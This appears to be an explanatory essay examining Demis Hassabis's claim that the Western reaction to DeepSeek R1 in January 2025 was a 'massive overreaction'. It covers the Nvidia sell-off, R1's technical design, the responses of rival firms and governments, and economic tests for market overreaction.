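# Demis Hassabis's judgment that the January 2025 reaction to DeepSeek R1 was a "massive overreaction"

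## What Hassabis said at Davos and what R1 was

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It scored close to o1, a model the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free and reported that the computing to train its underlying model cost about $5.6 million, a small sum by American standards. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and people in Western companies and governments asked whether America was losing its lead in AI. A year after the release, on 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis called the response to DeepSeek "a massive overreaction in the West". He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory and a direct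 competitor of DeepSeek.

Hassabis was speaking to Emily Chang of Bloomberg in a 26-minute interview at Bloomberg House in Davos, during the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. Bloomberg led with a different remark, under the headline "DeepMind CEO Says Chinese AI Firms Are 6 Months Behind the West". The fullest written account of the passage on China is Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a third-party summary whose quotations may not be exact. Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026), a commentary by the technology writer Yu Dawei, reports the same points about cost, innovation and the six-month gap, though it dates them to 21 January.

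### The argument

The interview ranged from robots to the meaning of work, and Hassabis did not set out his view of China step by step. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. DeepSeek exaggerated how little computing power it had used.
2. R1 leaned on Western models. DeepSeek had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on text that leading Western models produced, so it "wasn't sort of de novo".
3. Chinese companies had caught up quickly but had yet to show that they could "innovate beyond the frontier", the frontier being the most capable models available at a given date.
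4. Those companies, ByteDance above all, were "maybe only six months behind", and not one or two years.
5. So the West was wrong to treat R1's arrival as "cataclysmic".

As Stellar Moments presents it, the complaint about computing power depends on the complaint about Western models. On this reading, DeepSeek's figures were too low because other companies had already paid for part of what went into R1. In Paris a year earlier, Hassabis had made a different objection, that DeepSeek had left most of its own spending out of the number. Both could be right, and they are easy to confuse because the word "exaggerated" covers both. But DeepSeek's accounts would settle the Paris objection, while its training data would settle the later one.

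Hassabis's point about innovation depends heavily on what counts as innovation. He told Chang that Google DeepMind had made "about 90% of the breakthroughs" on which the AI industry relies. He included the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly every large language model now uses. Few laboratories have produced anything comparable, so it is hardly surprising that DeepSeek falls short of that standard. A lab can also threaten its competitors without such an invention if it can make much the same product for much less money.

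Unlike his other points, Hassabis's six-month estimate seems to count against him. If most people in the West had thought Chinese labs were one or two years behind, and the true gap was six months, they had good reason to change their minds, and R1 prompted them to do so. The estimate supports his conclusion only if people in January 2025 came to believe that China had caught up or gone ahead. The dates also don't match, because Hassabis was describing where Chinese labs stood in January 2026, after another year of work, while the reaction concerned where they stood in January 2025.

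It is also not quite clear whose lag he was measuring. Bloomberg's headline refers to Chinese AI firms in general. Caixin applies the six months to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs the Doubao chatbot. According to Stellar Moments, he gave the number for Chinese companies and singled out ByteDance as the most capable. None of the three accounts includes a figure from him for DeepSeek itself.

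### The same view in London and Paris

Hassabis had said much of this a few days before. On Friday 16 January 2026, CNBC launched a podcast, *The Tech Download*, with an interview that its reporters Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach had recorded with him in London. "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point," he said of Chinese models. *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026) reported that this was a smaller gap than he would have expected one or two years earlier. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* quotes more of his answer. He grants that Chinese labs can catch up and stay very close, then asks whether they can come up with something "like a new transformer" that gets past the frontier, and says, "I don't think that's been shown yet."

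He also gave CNBC an explanation for the lack of Chinese breakthroughs, which is missing from the accounts of the Davos interview. According to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), he thought inventing something was "about 100 times harder" than copying it, and attributed the lack of breakthroughs partly to a "mentality issue". He compared his own laboratory to a modern Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm that produced the transistor. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) also reports that he blamed mindset more than talent or hardware. Many people in Washington hold nearly the reverse view, that Chinese labs have the talent but are held back by a shortage of advanced chips. Hassabis gave no evidence for his explanation in either account, and it would be hard to test as stated.

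Some outlets mixed up the London and Davos interviews. Telecomlive's *‘China is moving incredibly fast’*, for instance, places Hassabis's "only months behind" remark at the World Economic Forum on 15 January, four days before the forum opened.

The trade press mostly took the CNBC interview as a warning that China was closing in. Four days later, Hassabis expressed nearly the same opinion at Davos, where it came across as reassurance that the West had panicked. His opinion had not changed, but the comparison had. Chinese labs were closer than he and others had expected in 2024 but further behind than people had feared in the last week of January 2025, and it is consistent to believe both.

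Hassabis was already playing down DeepSeek's work two weeks after the crash, so his verdict at Davos was not a product of hindsight. By January 2026 Nvidia's shares had recovered (Caixin puts them nearly 80% above their low of the year before), which made it easier to call the reaction excessive. But he had spoken to Bloomberg Television on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris. *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025) reports that he called the notion that DeepSeek had built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He said DeepSeek seemed to have "only reported the cost of the final training round", a fraction of the whole, and to have relied on some Western models. He saw no "silver bullet technologies" in the work, and said that DeepSeek was "not an outlier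 on the efficiency curve".

The efficiency curve is the important part of that. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as researchers find better methods, so one should expect cheaper models each year. Hassabis claimed that R1 was roughly on this trend. If so, investors could learn little from DeepSeek's low costs about the economics of AI that they could not have worked out the month before. This is his strongest point on the subject in either year, and it can be checked against numbers.

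In the same interview, Hassabis also called R1 a "very impressive piece of work" and praised the team behind it, according to BGR's *Google AI Chief Says DeepSeek's $6 Million Claim Is 'Exaggerated'*. Two days later, he reportedly told Google DeepMind's employees at an all-staff meeting that he was not worried about DeepSeek, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis ‘Calm and Confident’ About AI Strategy*.

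By mid-February 2025 Hassabis already held his views on cost and on Western models, and something close to his view on innovation. Only the six-month figure came later. Holding these views early does not make them well founded. In Paris he did not specify which Western models DeepSeek had drawn on or how he knew, and he hedged both of his main claims with "seems".

### A competitor's judgment

Hassabis is about as well qualified as anyone to judge an AI model. He co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google four years later, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team and made him chief executive of the combined laboratory, to lead development of its most capable systems. Those systems, the Gemini models, compete with DeepSeek's for users and developers.

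He also had a large stake in the answer. In the week before the Paris interview, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had announced plans for $75 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, to be spent on its cloud-computing division and services such as Gemini. Nvidia's shares had fallen because investors feared that good models might no longer need so much hardware. If they were right, Alphabet was about to waste a great deal of money, and its head of AI could hardly have said so on television. Hassabis went further and told Bloomberg that Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek in its ratio of cost to performance. "We just don't talk about it very much," he added, as Sun and Mackenzie quote him. Gemini may have been more efficient, but a rival's claim without figures is weak evidence.

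By the time of Davos, his company's position was stronger. *The Day After AGI*, Versolexis' transcript of a panel at the same forum, records the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, recalling that a year earlier "we just had the DeepSeek moment" and Google DeepMind still seemed to be lagging OpenAI. Hassabis replied that he had always been confident of returning to the top of the leaderboards, and pointed to Gemini 3's progress. His laboratory's good year may have made it easier for him to be calm about Chinese competition.

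These grounds aren't enough to dismiss his opinion, though. The head of an American or British lab can also benefit from alarm about China, which brings government support and an argument against slowing down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, sat beside Hassabis on that panel and said he would like AI to develop more slowly, but that this was impossible while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Amodei also wanted the United States to stop selling chips to China. Hassabis could have used R1 to raise alarm in this way, but he did not. The six-month estimate also conceded that his competitors were close behind him. Still, his claims need support from someone else where they serve his interests, above all on what R1 cost.

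Hassabis made all the remarks about DeepSeek quoted above as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a post he no longer holds. Google announced changes at the laboratory on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a message from Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described a major restructuring after delays to models and a run of prominent departures. Google's *Featured authors* page now lists Hassabis as Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet.

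### DeepSeek and its model

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to Brandsit's *One year has passed since the launch of DeepSeek*, this backing lets it put research ahead of quick revenue because it has no outside investors to satisfy. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a programmer who spent about fifteen years in quantitative trading, the buying and selling of securities by algorithm. 沈 (2026) writes in *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人*, a Hangzhou newspaper's profile of Liang and Hassabis, that Liang has no social media accounts and gives no public speeches. When asked about his aims at a four-hour meeting in 2026, Liang talked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and did not mention the company's valuation or number of users. Hassabis has been pursuing artificial general intelligence since 2010.

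In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model that answers straight away. It built R1 by training V3 further. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok rates V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 as comparable to o1, each at a small fraction of the price.

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and it produces its answer one token at a time. Companies measure and price the use of their models in tokens. A model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. R1 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token because DeepSeek used a design called a mixture of experts. Most layers of the network contain 256 small blocks, the "experts", and a routing step selects eight of them for each token and skips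 the rest. Each token therefore takes roughly as much computation as it would in a model one eighteenth the size.

Using only some of the experts for each token saves computation but not memory. A machine running R1 still has to hold all 671 billion parameters, because the next token may need different experts. At one byte per parameter, the format DeepSeek used, they take up 671 gigabytes. Eight of the 80-gigabyte data-centre chips that Nvidia was selling when DeepSeek trained the model hold only 640. So although anyone could download R1, hardly anyone could run the full version at home.

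Training and use are separate expenses. In training, the developer passes an enormous amount of text through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters until its predictions improve. This takes weeks or months, and the developer pays for it once per model. Use, which engineers call inference, costs a little for every token the model produces, for as long as people keep using it. When people said in January 2025 that R1 was cheap, some meant cheap to train and others meant cheap to use. The $5.6 million is a training cost and does not directly measure what a user pays.

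R1 is a reasoning model: DeepSeek trained it, mainly through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before answering. The model attempted large numbers of problems, many in mathematics and programming, where a program could check the result, and the training procedure strengthened whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models do much better on hard problems, but they also produce far more text, sometimes thousands of tokens for a single question, so the price of a token matters more for R1 than it did for V3.

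OpenAI had built this kind of model first with o1, but it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. DeepSeek showed all of R1's reasoning, so a user who gave it a riddle could read each attempt, including the mistakes and restarts. Researchers could study this reasoning and train other models on it.

R1's other big difference from o1 was its open weights. DeepSeek published the parameters under a licence that allows commercial use, so other companies could run R1 on their own machines, alter it and sell access to it at any price. Customers could use o1 only through OpenAI or its partners. 沈 presents the open release as Liang's deliberate choice to give up short-term income while others in the industry were pushing paid access. People often call R1 "open source", which is a little generous, because DeepSeek did not release the training data or the full training code. Outsiders could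 therefore test what R1 does far more easily than they could check how DeepSeek had made it, which was the subject of nearly all of Hassabis's doubts.

DeepSeek reported training on Nvidia's H800, an accelerator, which is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, thousands of operations at a time. A large training run spreads its work over many accelerators, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip with slower links between chips, which complied with the rules at the time. Training on H800s can lose time waiting for data to move, so DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of effort into arranging the work so that the chips could keep calculating during transfers.

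The last term, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. This is usually much cheaper than teaching the second model the same skills from scratch. The technique itself is legitimate. Google listed distillation among its researchers' achievements when it announced the 2023 merger, and DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1, made by distilling R1 into models from Alibaba and Meta. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. By the time Hassabis spoke in Paris, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group with ties to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data in this way.

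## How markets, companies and governments reacted in January 2025

Little of the information behind the crash of 27 January 2025 was new. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in late December, with V3. It launched its phone app on 10 January and R1 on 20 January, and American AI shares were still rising on 22 January. Over the next five days, more people heard of DeepSeek and more of them came to believe its figures.

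### The week before the crash

R1 came out on a Monday, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. AI-related shares rallied that Wednesday because Trump had announced Stargate, a private venture to build AI data centres in the United States for a planned $500 billion, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*. R1 was already public when investors bid up these shares, which they sold off the following Monday. The financial press had barely noticed the model at the time of the rally. The earliest item in Sherwood News' *A quick and dirty timeline of the market's DeepSeekFreak* (2025) is a Dow Jones report from the Wednesday of the rally, which mentions R1 under a headline about ByteDance.

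Executives in the industry were better informed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley's Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) reports that many of them were in Davos that week, where they talked a good deal about staying ahead of China. "We're probably a year-plus ahead in models," said Ruth Porat, president of Alphabet, though she added that the lead was not a foregone conclusion. Alphabet is the parent of Hassabis's company, so her estimate shows what a well-placed person there believed just before the crash.

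Coverage grew from Thursday. *Nature* reported that R1 had thrilled scientists, and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that "being efficient with your resources matters more than compute scale alone". On Saturday 25 January the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Silicon Valley was raving about the model. It compared DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million with the $100 million to $1 billion that Dario Amodei had given as the cost of building a model.

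On the same Saturday, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a first outside check of DeepSeek's method. They took a small Alibaba model, with 7 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on only 8,000 mathematics problems. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that the model's score on AIME, an American school competition, rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The model's reasoning also grew longer and it began to check its own work, as DeepSeek had described. This was good evidence that the method worked, but it did not test how much DeepSeek had spent.

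By Thursday, Americans had downloaded DeepSeek's app to iPhones only about 99,000 times, according to estimates in Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025). By Sunday it was second among the top apps in Apple's US store, behind ChatGPT. It reached first place over the weekend according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, but on Monday according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Anyone can look up and understand a chart position, unlike a score on a reasoning test.

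The weekend explains part of the delay. American exchanges were closed while newspapers covered the story, the app rose in popularity and many excited posts appeared, so investors in New York could not react until Monday. Selling began in Asia, where shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor and one of Stargate's backers, fell 8.3%. It then spread to Europe and the United States.

The order of events fits two plausible explanations for the rest of the delay. Investors may have sensibly waited for people outside DeepSeek to try the model before believing an obscure company's claims about it. Or they may have ignored the claims until they were widely discussed, and then sold because others were selling.

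### The losses of 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Some reports put the loss in market value at $589 billion and others at $593 billion, apparently because of a 16-cent difference in the reported closing price. NBC DFW gives $118.58, while Carew and colleagues give $118.42, which was $24.20 below Friday's close. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2024) lists 24.49 billion shares, so a fall of $24.04 per share is a loss of $589 billion, and a fall of $24.20 is a loss of $593 billion. The 16.86% decline reported in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) matches the higher closing price.

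Either figure was a record one-day loss for a single company, more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had also set, in September 2024. The Nasdaq, the American index with the most technology companies, dropped 3.1%, or roughly $1 trillion, according to The Week (2025).

Other chipmakers fell about as far as Nvidia. Broadcom lost 17.4% and Marvell 19.1%. Some data centre suppliers fell further, with Vertiv, which builds data centre infrastructure, down 29.9%. Oracle, another of Stargate's backers, lost 13.8%. Investors also sold shares in electricity companies, because they had bought them expecting data centres to need enormous amounts of power. Vistra fell 28.3% and Constellation Energy 20.8%.

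Shares in the companies that compete with DeepSeek's models did better than shares in the firms that sell equipment and electricity for AI, which fell heavily. Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, fell 2.1%. Meta's shares were up at midday, according to AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). These companies would probably have fallen most if investors had mainly feared that China would beat America at making AI.

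Many of the affected shares recovered quickly. Sherwood News noted a year later that the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, made up its losses within days.

### How attention spread

Like investors, users of the social network Bluesky noticed DeepSeek a week late. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) collected the posts of users in 17 groups, six concerned with AI (including researchers, artists, and activists for and against it) and eleven with academic disciplines. They found members through "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts that Bluesky users make for one another, and counted every post from 1 January to 1 March 2025 that contained "deepseek" or "deep seek".

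Discussion of R1 rose slightly after its release on 20 January among four groups close to the technology: AI researchers, a general AI group, computer scientists and engineers. It stayed largely flat in the other groups until 27 January, as most people outside the field heard of R1 with the app and the crash. In nearly all the groups with enough data, discussion peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of 27 January.

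The study also examined whether people picked up the topic from accounts they followed or from outside sources such as newspapers. It adapted a model of epidemics, in which "infection" means starting to post about DeepSeek. A user who has not yet posted about it starts at a rate of *βe* + *μ*, where *e* is the expected number of accounts the user follows that are currently posting about it, *β* is the influence of each such account, and *μ* is the influence of everything outside the network. The study estimated *μ* for 27 January using only users who followed nobody then posting about DeepSeek, and compared the result with a quiet period.

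They summarised the spread inside each group with a reproduction number, *R*₀ = *βλ*/*γ*, where *λ* measures how strongly the group's pattern of follows amplifies a topic and *γ* is the rate at which people stop posting. A topic can grow by passing from user to user if *R*₀ is above 1, but it dies out if *R*₀ is below 1 unless outside news sustains it.

The main result is that a larger rise in the influence of outside news did not mean a higher *R*₀. Outside influence rose about 77-fold among computer scientists and 76-fold among geneticists, but *R*₀ was 1.46 for the computer scientists and only 0.74 for the geneticists. Among economists, outside influence rose 342-fold, yet their *R*₀ was barely above 1. However, a group that had hardly mentioned DeepSeek before could reach a high multiple with few posts, and only 5.1% of the economists posted about it, against 9.7% of the computer scientists.

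Huynh and colleagues also tracked mentions of five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest weekly peak, when R1 launched, then fell to a low, flat level without a comparable revival. That looks like a burst of excitement, although people can keep using a product after they stop posting about it.

The study relies on starter packs, which favour prominent accounts, and on keyword counts, which cannot distinguish alarm from admiration. It dates the outside shock to 27 January because the app, the crash and the press coverage coincided then, so it cannot show which of them prompted the discussion. Its model also attributes any earlier outside influence to the network.

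### Investors and the demand for chips

Investors, users, rival companies and politicians were responding to different things, though Hassabis spoke at Davos of a single overreaction. Share prices reflected a belief that AI would need fewer accelerators than people had assumed. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Carew and colleagues that DeepSeek could mean "less demand for chips", less new power generation and fewer large data centres. *Barron's*, a financial magazine, warned that the massive expense of the past two years "may have been wasted" and that a market crash could follow. David Morrison, an analyst at the broker Trade Nation, thought the threat of cheap Chinese models had forced investors to reconsider capital spending and share prices.

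Jacobsen and *Barron's* both made their assessments conditional on DeepSeek's claims being true. An investor who thought DeepSeek was probably exaggerating, but saw a fair chance that it wasn't, could reasonably pay less for Nvidia than the week before. The shares were also expensive, at 56 times the company's earnings, a price that depended on years of further growth. This makes it harder to call the fall irrational just because DeepSeek's figures later looked too good.

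Many people called the reaction excessive on the day. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor wrote that the fear of a peak in chip spending was "farthest from the truth" and advised their clients to buy Nvidia. Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, wrote, "The markets are getting it wrong" (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). By the next day investors were hearing warnings not to overreact (Evans, 2025, *Why it's not over for Nvidia or these mega-cap tech stocks*), a year before Hassabis used the word "overreaction" in Davos.

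The main argument on this side was the Jevons paradox, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked that Monday. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, noticed that when people learned to use a resource more efficiently, they tended to consume more of it in total. If a new method cuts the computing needed for each answer to a tenth, the need for chips rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Kahn thought a large increase in use was likely, because high running costs had kept many companies from finding profitable uses for AI. He added that reasoning models give better answers when they use more computing while answering.

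The paradox doesn't always occur, because it depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which nobody had measured for AI in January 2025. Nvidia's shares over the following year fit Nadella and Gelsinger's forecast better than the opposing one, but on the day both were only forecasts.

Some of the reassurance was also poorly reasoned. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, called the sell-off an "over-reaction" because he said DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers, not data centres. But the phone app only sends questions to a data centre, where the model runs. Kahn made a similar mistake when he wrote that R1 was small enough for a laptop, which was true only of the smaller models DeepSeek had distilled from it. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, a well-known enthusiast for technology shares, had a better reason. He argued that making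 a competitive chatbot was very different from building the infrastructure that big companies use, and that no major American company would run its AI on DeepSeek (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

### The public and the app

People who downloaded the app were acting on a simpler belief, that a free chatbot was worth trying. DeepSeek gave them unlimited use of R1 at no charge. OpenAI charged $200 a month for unlimited use of o1 and at least $20 for limited use, and had not yet given free ChatGPT users any reasoning model. For most people, DeepSeek offered the first chance to use a reasoning model without paying.

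Much of the interest came from outside the United States. According to Appfigures, China accounted for 35% of iPhone downloads and the United States for 15%, while Algeria and Egypt led on Google's store. Google's Gemini app, made by Hassabis's laboratory, ranked 29th in the US chart that Sunday.

The app held first place through Monday, although users complained that it censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). DeepSeek also restricted new registrations that day, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". None of this bears on how many chips the world will need or which country leads in AI. Millions of people trying a free app hardly seems like an overreaction, unless they gave it information they should have kept private.

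### Rival companies

DeepSeek's competitors praised R1 and kept spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Monday night that it was "an impressive model" for the price and that having a new competitor was "legit invigorating". He promised OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. He also wrote that computing power mattered more than ever to OpenAI's mission, while investors had concluded the opposite that afternoon.

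Four days later, on 31 January, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics, science and programming. Mercer and colleagues are only partly right to describe the release as a response to DeepSeek, because OpenAI had previewed the model in December and Altman had said on 17 January that it would ship in "a couple of weeks", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. *Wired* reported that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), but the model shipped exactly two weeks after Altman's statement, so OpenAI could hardly have brought it forward by more than a few days.

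Competition is probably clearer in OpenAI's prices. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI let free ChatGPT users try o3-mini and charged developers $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 93% less than for o1. In early February, Mercer and colleagues counted two OpenAI price cuts in the preceding days. The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* reports that Google introduced discounted Gemini tiers in the weeks after DeepSeek's app became popular. AI companies were already cutting prices before R1, so the timing does not prove that DeepSeek was the cause, but it suggests that rivals, including Hassabis's employer, Google, took DeepSeek's prices seriously.

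Nvidia, which had lost the most, called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" in a statement that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* quotes at length. The company also made two claims that it had obvious reasons to make, that DeepSeek had used computing power that complied fully with American export rules and that running such models "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs".

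Meta's spending was the hardest to defend, because Meta too gave its models away and was spending far more than DeepSeek claimed to. A few days before the crash, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced investment of up to $65 billion for 2025. Jeremy Goldman, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, wrote that DeepSeek could make this look "bloated, not visionary", according to Fortune (2025). On Meta's (2025) earnings call on 29 January, Zuckerberg said that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things" which Meta was still digesting and hoped to copy. He thought it was too early to have a strong opinion on what this meant for spending, but he would bet that building a lot of infrastructure would remain a major advantage. He pointed out that serving billions of users is expensive however little it costs to train the model, and that reasoning models make each answer more expensive.

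Zuckerberg's answer was the most candid of these. He admitted that Meta might "learn otherwise at some point", but he left the $65 billion plan unchanged. The executives who bought the chips therefore did not share the belief that led Nvidia's shareholders to sell, or at least did not act on it that week. Amodei also argued, in a January essay, that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend.

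### Politicians and commentators

In politics, the worry was about America's lead over China. On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and the phrase became the slogan for that worry. The Soviet Union started the space race in 1957 when it put the satellite Sputnik into orbit before the United States had launched one. The comparison implies that a rival has got ahead, or at least that it has abilities nobody suspected. The second description fits R1 much better, since R1 came out months after o1 and scored close to it. Andreessen also welcomed the model, calling it "a profound gift to the world" in another post.

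Trump told Republican members of Congress on Monday that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to concentrate on winning. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) also reports his less famous remark that a cheaper way of making AI was "a positive", because American companies could adopt it and get the same result for less money. This is compatible with the fall in Nvidia's shares, because money that buyers save on chips is revenue that chipmakers lose.

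David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed the race would be "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's order on AI safety the week before. Others also saw R1 as confirming what they already believed. Zuckerberg said the news had strengthened Meta's conviction about open models, which he wanted to become an American standard. Critics of the export controls on chips said R1 proved the controls had failed, but supporters disagreed.

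Kathleen Brooks, research director at the trading platform XTB, told AFP that China was challenging American dominance in technology and that the question was now whether it could "win the AI race". Hassabis's complaint at Davos about treating R1 as "cataclysmic" applies best to claims like hers. Trump and Sacks had said only that American companies faced serious competition and should not be complacent. Hassabis said much the same a year later, when he estimated that Chinese labs were about six months behind.

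Governments also began to restrict DeepSeek's products over privacy and security concerns. The company's privacy policy said it stored users' information on servers in China, and researchers had found more than a million of its chat histories exposed through a security lapse. By early February, the US Navy had banned its personnel from using the app and Italy had blocked it nationwide while its privacy regulator investigated, according to Mercer and colleagues. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on 4 February 2025, and the Czech Republic restricted their use in its public administration that July. Members of the US Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill to keep AI from China and other hostile countries out of federal agencies.

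These measures rest on the belief that a Chinese company's product may expose users' data or serve the interests of the Chinese state. These risks would be equally worrying if R1 had cost a hundred times more to train or had been a year behind o1. The worry about data applies mainly to DeepSeek's own app and website, because a company that runs the downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to China. A rule that also covers the open weights needs another reason, such as hidden flaws or political bias in the model.

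## What would make that reaction an overreaction

The word "overreaction" has two meanings that are easily confused. A reaction may be too large for the evidence people had at the time, or larger than later events justified. Suppose a town evacuates because a hurricane has a one in three chance of hitting it, and the storm then turns out to sea. The mayor was right to order the evacuation, even though it proved unnecessary. Conversely, an investor who sells everything because of a bad dream, a week before a crash, avoids the losses but had no good reason to sell.

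Calling the reaction an overreaction criticizes the people who reacted only if it means that they misjudged what could be known at the time. Hassabis evidently did intend a criticism, since he complained that the West had treated R1 as "cataclysmic". One of his reasons at Davos was that DeepSeek's cost figure was doubtful, which anyone could have suspected in January 2025 and many did, but another was where Chinese labs stood a year later, which nobody could have known when R1 came out.

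### How economists test for it

The standard test comes from De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* They pointed out that an overreaction implies an appropriate reaction to compare it with. They based theirs on Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. Psychologists had found that people break this rule in a consistent way, by giving too much weight to recent and dramatic information and too little to what they knew before.

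Economists can't observe what investors believe, so De Bondt and Thaler looked for evidence of overreaction in prices. If investors regularly push prices too far, prices should later reverse, and the size of the first move should be enough to predict the reversal. They tested this with monthly returns on New York Stock Exchange shares from 1926 to 1982. Every three years they ranked the shares by how far each had beaten or trailed the market over the previous 36 months. They put the best 35 in a "winner" portfolio and the worst 35 in a "loser" portfolio, then followed both for another 36 months.

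Over 16 rounds, the losers went on to beat the market by 19.6% on average, and the winners trailed it by 5.0%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The losers were also less risky than the winners by the usual measure, so extra risk does not explain their higher returns.

This result gives little help in judging a fall like Nvidia's, though people often cite it as if it showed that sharp falls are mistakes. Most of the reversal came in the second and third years, and after twelve months the gap was only 5.4%, too small to tell from chance. When De Bondt and Thaler ranked shares on a single year's returns, they found no reversal, and they did not study one-day falls. Later work also found momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well or badly to carry on that way. *Investor and market overreaction* (2020), a retrospective on the field, cites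 both momentum and reversals as evidence against perfectly rational markets.

Applying the test to Nvidia raises an odder problem. The stock had multiplied in price over the three years before R1, and it would have ranked among De Bondt and Thaler's winners even after losing 17%. Under their hypothesis, investors had been too enthusiastic beforehand, so the crash would be the start of a correction and Nvidia's returns from January 2025 would be poor.

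The test also needs many companies' shares. Each company's price moves with its own news, and the good and bad surprises roughly cancel only in an average over hundreds of cases. If one share falls and then recovers, we can't tell from the price alone whether investors corrected a mistake or learned something new.

### What a 17% fall implies about investors' beliefs

A simple calculation helps to show what investors would have had to believe. Call Nvidia's value *V* if R1 does no harm to its business. Suppose investors come to think there is a probability *p* of a future in which its long-run profits are lower by a share *d*. A fair price is then the average of the two futures, weighted by their probabilities:

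(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *V* = *V* × (1 − *p* × *d*)

So the price should fall by *p*, the chance of the loss, times *d*, the share of profits lost. A 17% fall fits a 34% chance that Nvidia's profits would halve, because 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17. It also fits a 17% chance that they would disappear, or a 68% chance that they would fall by a quarter. Investors can therefore sell at the lower price without thinking that disaster is likely.

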